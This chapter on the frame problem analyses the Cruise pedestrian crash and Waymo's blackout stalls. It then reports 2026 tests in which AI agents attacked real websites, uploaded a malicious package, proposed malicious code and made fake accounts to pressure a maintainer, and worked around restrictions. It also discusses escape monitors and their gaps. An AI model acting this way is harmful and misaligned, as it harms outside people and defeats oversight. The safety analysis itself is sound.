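Kuilman and Siebert, in their entry for the TAILOR handbook on trustworthy AI, ask what designers owe the public while the frame problem remains unsolved. They reason that an agent's model of the world may lack relevant inferences, that people can get hurt as a result, and that closing this gap would require solving the frame problem. They conclude that designers should know the limits of their systems and either explain them or "box" the agent's possible actions so that the limits are acceptable.

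M1's designers can state its limits even if they can't remove them. If they could list every consequence M1 would miss, they could add them all to its rules. But they can describe the limits in broader terms, for example by saying that they have tested M1 only with towers standing in the open. They can also restrict its actions without knowing what it will miss, for example by putting a fence around the red tower to protect it from M1.

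Somebody still has to judge whether the remaining limits are acceptable, and two incidents with driverless cars in San Francisco show how hard that is to do beforehand.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise crossed an intersection beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the Cruise car began to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

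Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed the results with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in that filing to draw safety lessons. The table shows what information the car had and what its software did with it. Lidar measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds from impact | Information in the car's systems | What the software did |
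|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian could meet | Did not consider that the two might collide |
| −2.9 | A camera recorded the Nissan hitting her | Kept the car at about 17.6 mph |
| 0 | Only her raised leg was in view of the lidar | Inferred an impact on the side of the car |
| 1.83 | The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge | Began to pull over |
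| 3.8 | A wheel spun because her body resisted the car's movement | Recorded a traction control event |
| 5.8 | One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others | Entered a degraded state and began to stop |

The software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so it pulled the vehicle over instead of making an emergency stop. A camera on the left showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the pullover, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

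Exponent names the false inference of a side impact as the root cause of the pullover, and the map error as a contributing factor. It does not describe any of this as a frame problem, so that description is an interpretation, and it fits some parts of the crash better than others.

It fits the seconds before the impact well. The software had predicted both paths but checked them only for conflicts with the car's own route. R1 likewise had the fact it needed about the bomb but didn't use it. The mistake about the side impact is different because the software had the pedestrian's location wrong. It resembles a robot that takes the bomb into account but has it wrongly recorded as being on a shelf.

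The pullover is closer to the qualification problem. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, but not if someone is under the car, and the software began the manoeuvre without establishing that nobody was. Koopman writes that the car behaved as if it were "forgetting" the pedestrian, which describes the moments before the impact better than the pullover. Losing track of where she was affected the software's response. Losing track of what she was did not, because, according to Exponent, the software treated anything it hit that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

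Koopman and Exponent disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she had just landed in its lane, and doubts that a human driver could have reacted in time. Koopman thinks the car had earlier warnings, since it had tracked her while she was stuck in traffic. Both fault the pullover that followed. Exponent says an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

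Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and updated it. The update was intended to correct the response to this kind of collision, which Cruise had not provided for until it happened. Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's closing summary of its investigation. Cruise had stopped operating by the time the investigation closed.

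### The San Francisco power cut

Unlike Cruise's car, which moved too soon, Waymo's cars waited too long when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests caused a backlog.

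Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and Waymo suspended service 55 minutes later. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

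The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars. It also says at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. San Francisco's city agencies jointly told the regulator that emergency dispatchers had also faced long waits and slow responses.

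Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention the frame problem, so that description is again an interpretation. Each car had correctly registered the dark signal but apparently did not use the fact that the whole district had lost power. This fact would have confirmed that the signal was off and implied that many other cars would be sending the same request. Waymo's remedy supports this reading. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

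A car waiting at a dark traffic signal looks like R2D1 sitting outside the room, but the car had handed the decision to a person, while R2D1 was busy with its own deductions. Some of the cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that this gridlock may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent, because one car may have to move before another can.

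### Noticing a consequence and going ahead

Cruise's software never registered that a person was under the car. Other systems register a problem and go ahead anyway, as GLM-5.1 often did when it detected a trap in a request and complied. Supplying a fact can help an agent that overlooked it, but not one that already had it. An investigator can therefore supply the fact and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

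In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks, with internet access on and the usual misuse filters off. It found that during one run, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute then reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour.

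The institute then replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. If it had attacked only because it overlooked that the target was real, supplying that fact should have lowered the rate.

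Anthropic had similar incidents in tests built by an outside partner. As The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software.

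These models acted on a false statement from the people in charge, as GI-1 did, but that can't be the whole explanation for their behaviour. When Anthropic later edited a transcript to give Mythos 5 stronger signs that its surroundings were real, the model recognised that real harm had become more likely and attacked anyway.

Neither experiment proves that the model fully believed its target was real. Models are often given invented targets in tests, and one that acknowledges a greater possibility of harm may still think it is more likely to be in a simulation. This is hardly more reassuring for an operator, because telling a model the truth about its situation is a weak safeguard if the model discounts what people tell it. Anthropic adds that the models stayed within the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use.

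Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less extreme behaviour. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An agent that works around a restriction has detected it, but may have treated it only as an obstacle. Suppose a web form rejects a blank phone number, so the agent enters an invented one. The agent may not have considered that the form's owner wants a real number, or that someone might call the invented one. Or it may have considered both and continued anyway. Its actions are the same in either case, so to tell which happened, an investigator needs to read its written reasoning or rerun the task with the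 owner's purpose stated.

### What tests can establish

If nobody can list all the facts that might matter, nobody can test an agent on all of them. Testers can still estimate how often it fails in situations like the ones they try. Suppose it passes n independent trials without a failure. The highest failure rate p that is compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies:

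(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the agent will face the same mix of situations in use. In its report, Cruise called the October crash the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. By the formula, five million miles without such an injury suggests a rate of at most about one per 1.7 million miles. But that record gives almost no information about what the car would do with a person underneath it, because that situation had presumably never come up.

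A human driving test doesn't cover what to do after running someone over, and doesn't need to, because anyone who can pass it would stop and look. Cognitive wheels make a machine's behavior harder to predict because passing a test doesn't show that the machine has such basic responses. Cruise's car could handle millions of miles of traffic and still lack a response that every competent driver has.

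Testers can try to create rare situations instead of waiting for them. They can give an agent a pair of cases that differ in one fact, like those Li and colleagues used to measure selectivity, to see whether it responds to that fact, but they have to think of the fact first. Testers can also start an agent on a bad course of action and see whether it continues.

Anthropic has tested its coding agent, Claude Code, in this way, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. When the testers supplied the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. On another test in the report, the final version of Mythos Preview had a total failure rate of 0.8%, against 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

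Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. This doesn't contradict the much higher rates for destructive behaviour, since those come from tests designed to provoke it. Users can estimate how often trouble will occur from the monitoring figure and use the tests to learn how the agent behaves once something has gone wrong. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 1,000 cases in ten million outputs. Monitoring can also miss cases, so the true rate may be higher.

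### Safeguards for facts the agent misses

Since tests can't cover every relevant fact, a good safeguard should work even when the agent overlooks one. Limited permissions do this best. An agent with no internet connection cannot attack a real website, whether it believes it is in a simulation, knows it isn't, or never considers the question. Kuilman and Siebert call this kind of restriction "boxing" an agent's actions. But the agent also can't do legitimate work that needs the connection, such as looking up documentation.

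The restriction must also be enforced. In Anthropic's incidents, according to the instructions, there was no internet access, but the network allowed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an extra safeguard, a program that watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects against an agent that ignores information it has, but only if the program recognises the attempt. It could miss a new kind of escape or end a harmless task by mistake.

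Reversible actions limit the damage from a mistake. If a coding agent deletes the wrong files, a backup lets its owner restore them even if neither the agent nor the owner foresaw the error. A side-effect penalty, by contrast, discourages only the effects that an agent predicts. Backups take up storage and add some delay, and they can't undo an injury or recall private data that has reached a stranger.

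Holding an action for approval can keep it reversible for longer. In the AISI incident, the malicious code was a proposed change that would enter the project only if its maintainer accepted it. But the institute found that the model also made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. A review step protects a project only as well as the reviewer can resist being misled, which is the weakness Briggs found in his robots.

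Asking a person can supply a fact that the agent lacks, but an agent that asks only when it sees a problem won't ask about the problems it overlooks. A fixed rule about when to ask avoids this. Koopman argues that Cruise's car should have needed at least a remote worker's approval before it moved again. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. By then the car was already pulling over. If it had waited a few seconds, a person could have told it to stay where it was.

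*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also suggests waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian, or keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is developing. A safety driver can act at once, but the company has to pay one for every car. Waiting for a remote worker is cheaper, though a car that stops after every minor bump will block traffic.

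Remote help also has limited capacity. Suppose a company's remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, the cars hardly wait. If 15 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait half an hour. Requests are likely to arrive together, because cars with the same software need help in the same situations. In San Francisco, the power cut led many cars to send the same question just when a slow answer did the most harm.

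Outsiders can't judge whether the safeguard is adequate without knowing this capacity. At a city hearing in March 2026 on the power cut, Waymo's representatives declined to say how many remote operators the company had for its fleet, according to SFCTA. Kuilman and Siebert would presumably count that number among the limits a designer should explain.

Companies and regulators can also limit the conditions in which a system operates. This makes it easier to foresee what will matter, as with the program that dealt with a single system on the Space Shuttle, but it also makes the product less useful. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo's cars off its freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

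Limiting where cars may drive doesn't keep conditions there from changing. San Francisco's streets were within Waymo's permitted area before and during the power cut. Waymo's update gave the cars information about blackouts, but the next disruption may be something else. The day after the news of the freeway order, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company had again suspended service in the city. Several of its cars had been unable to get through flooded streets during a storm and had caused traffic jams.
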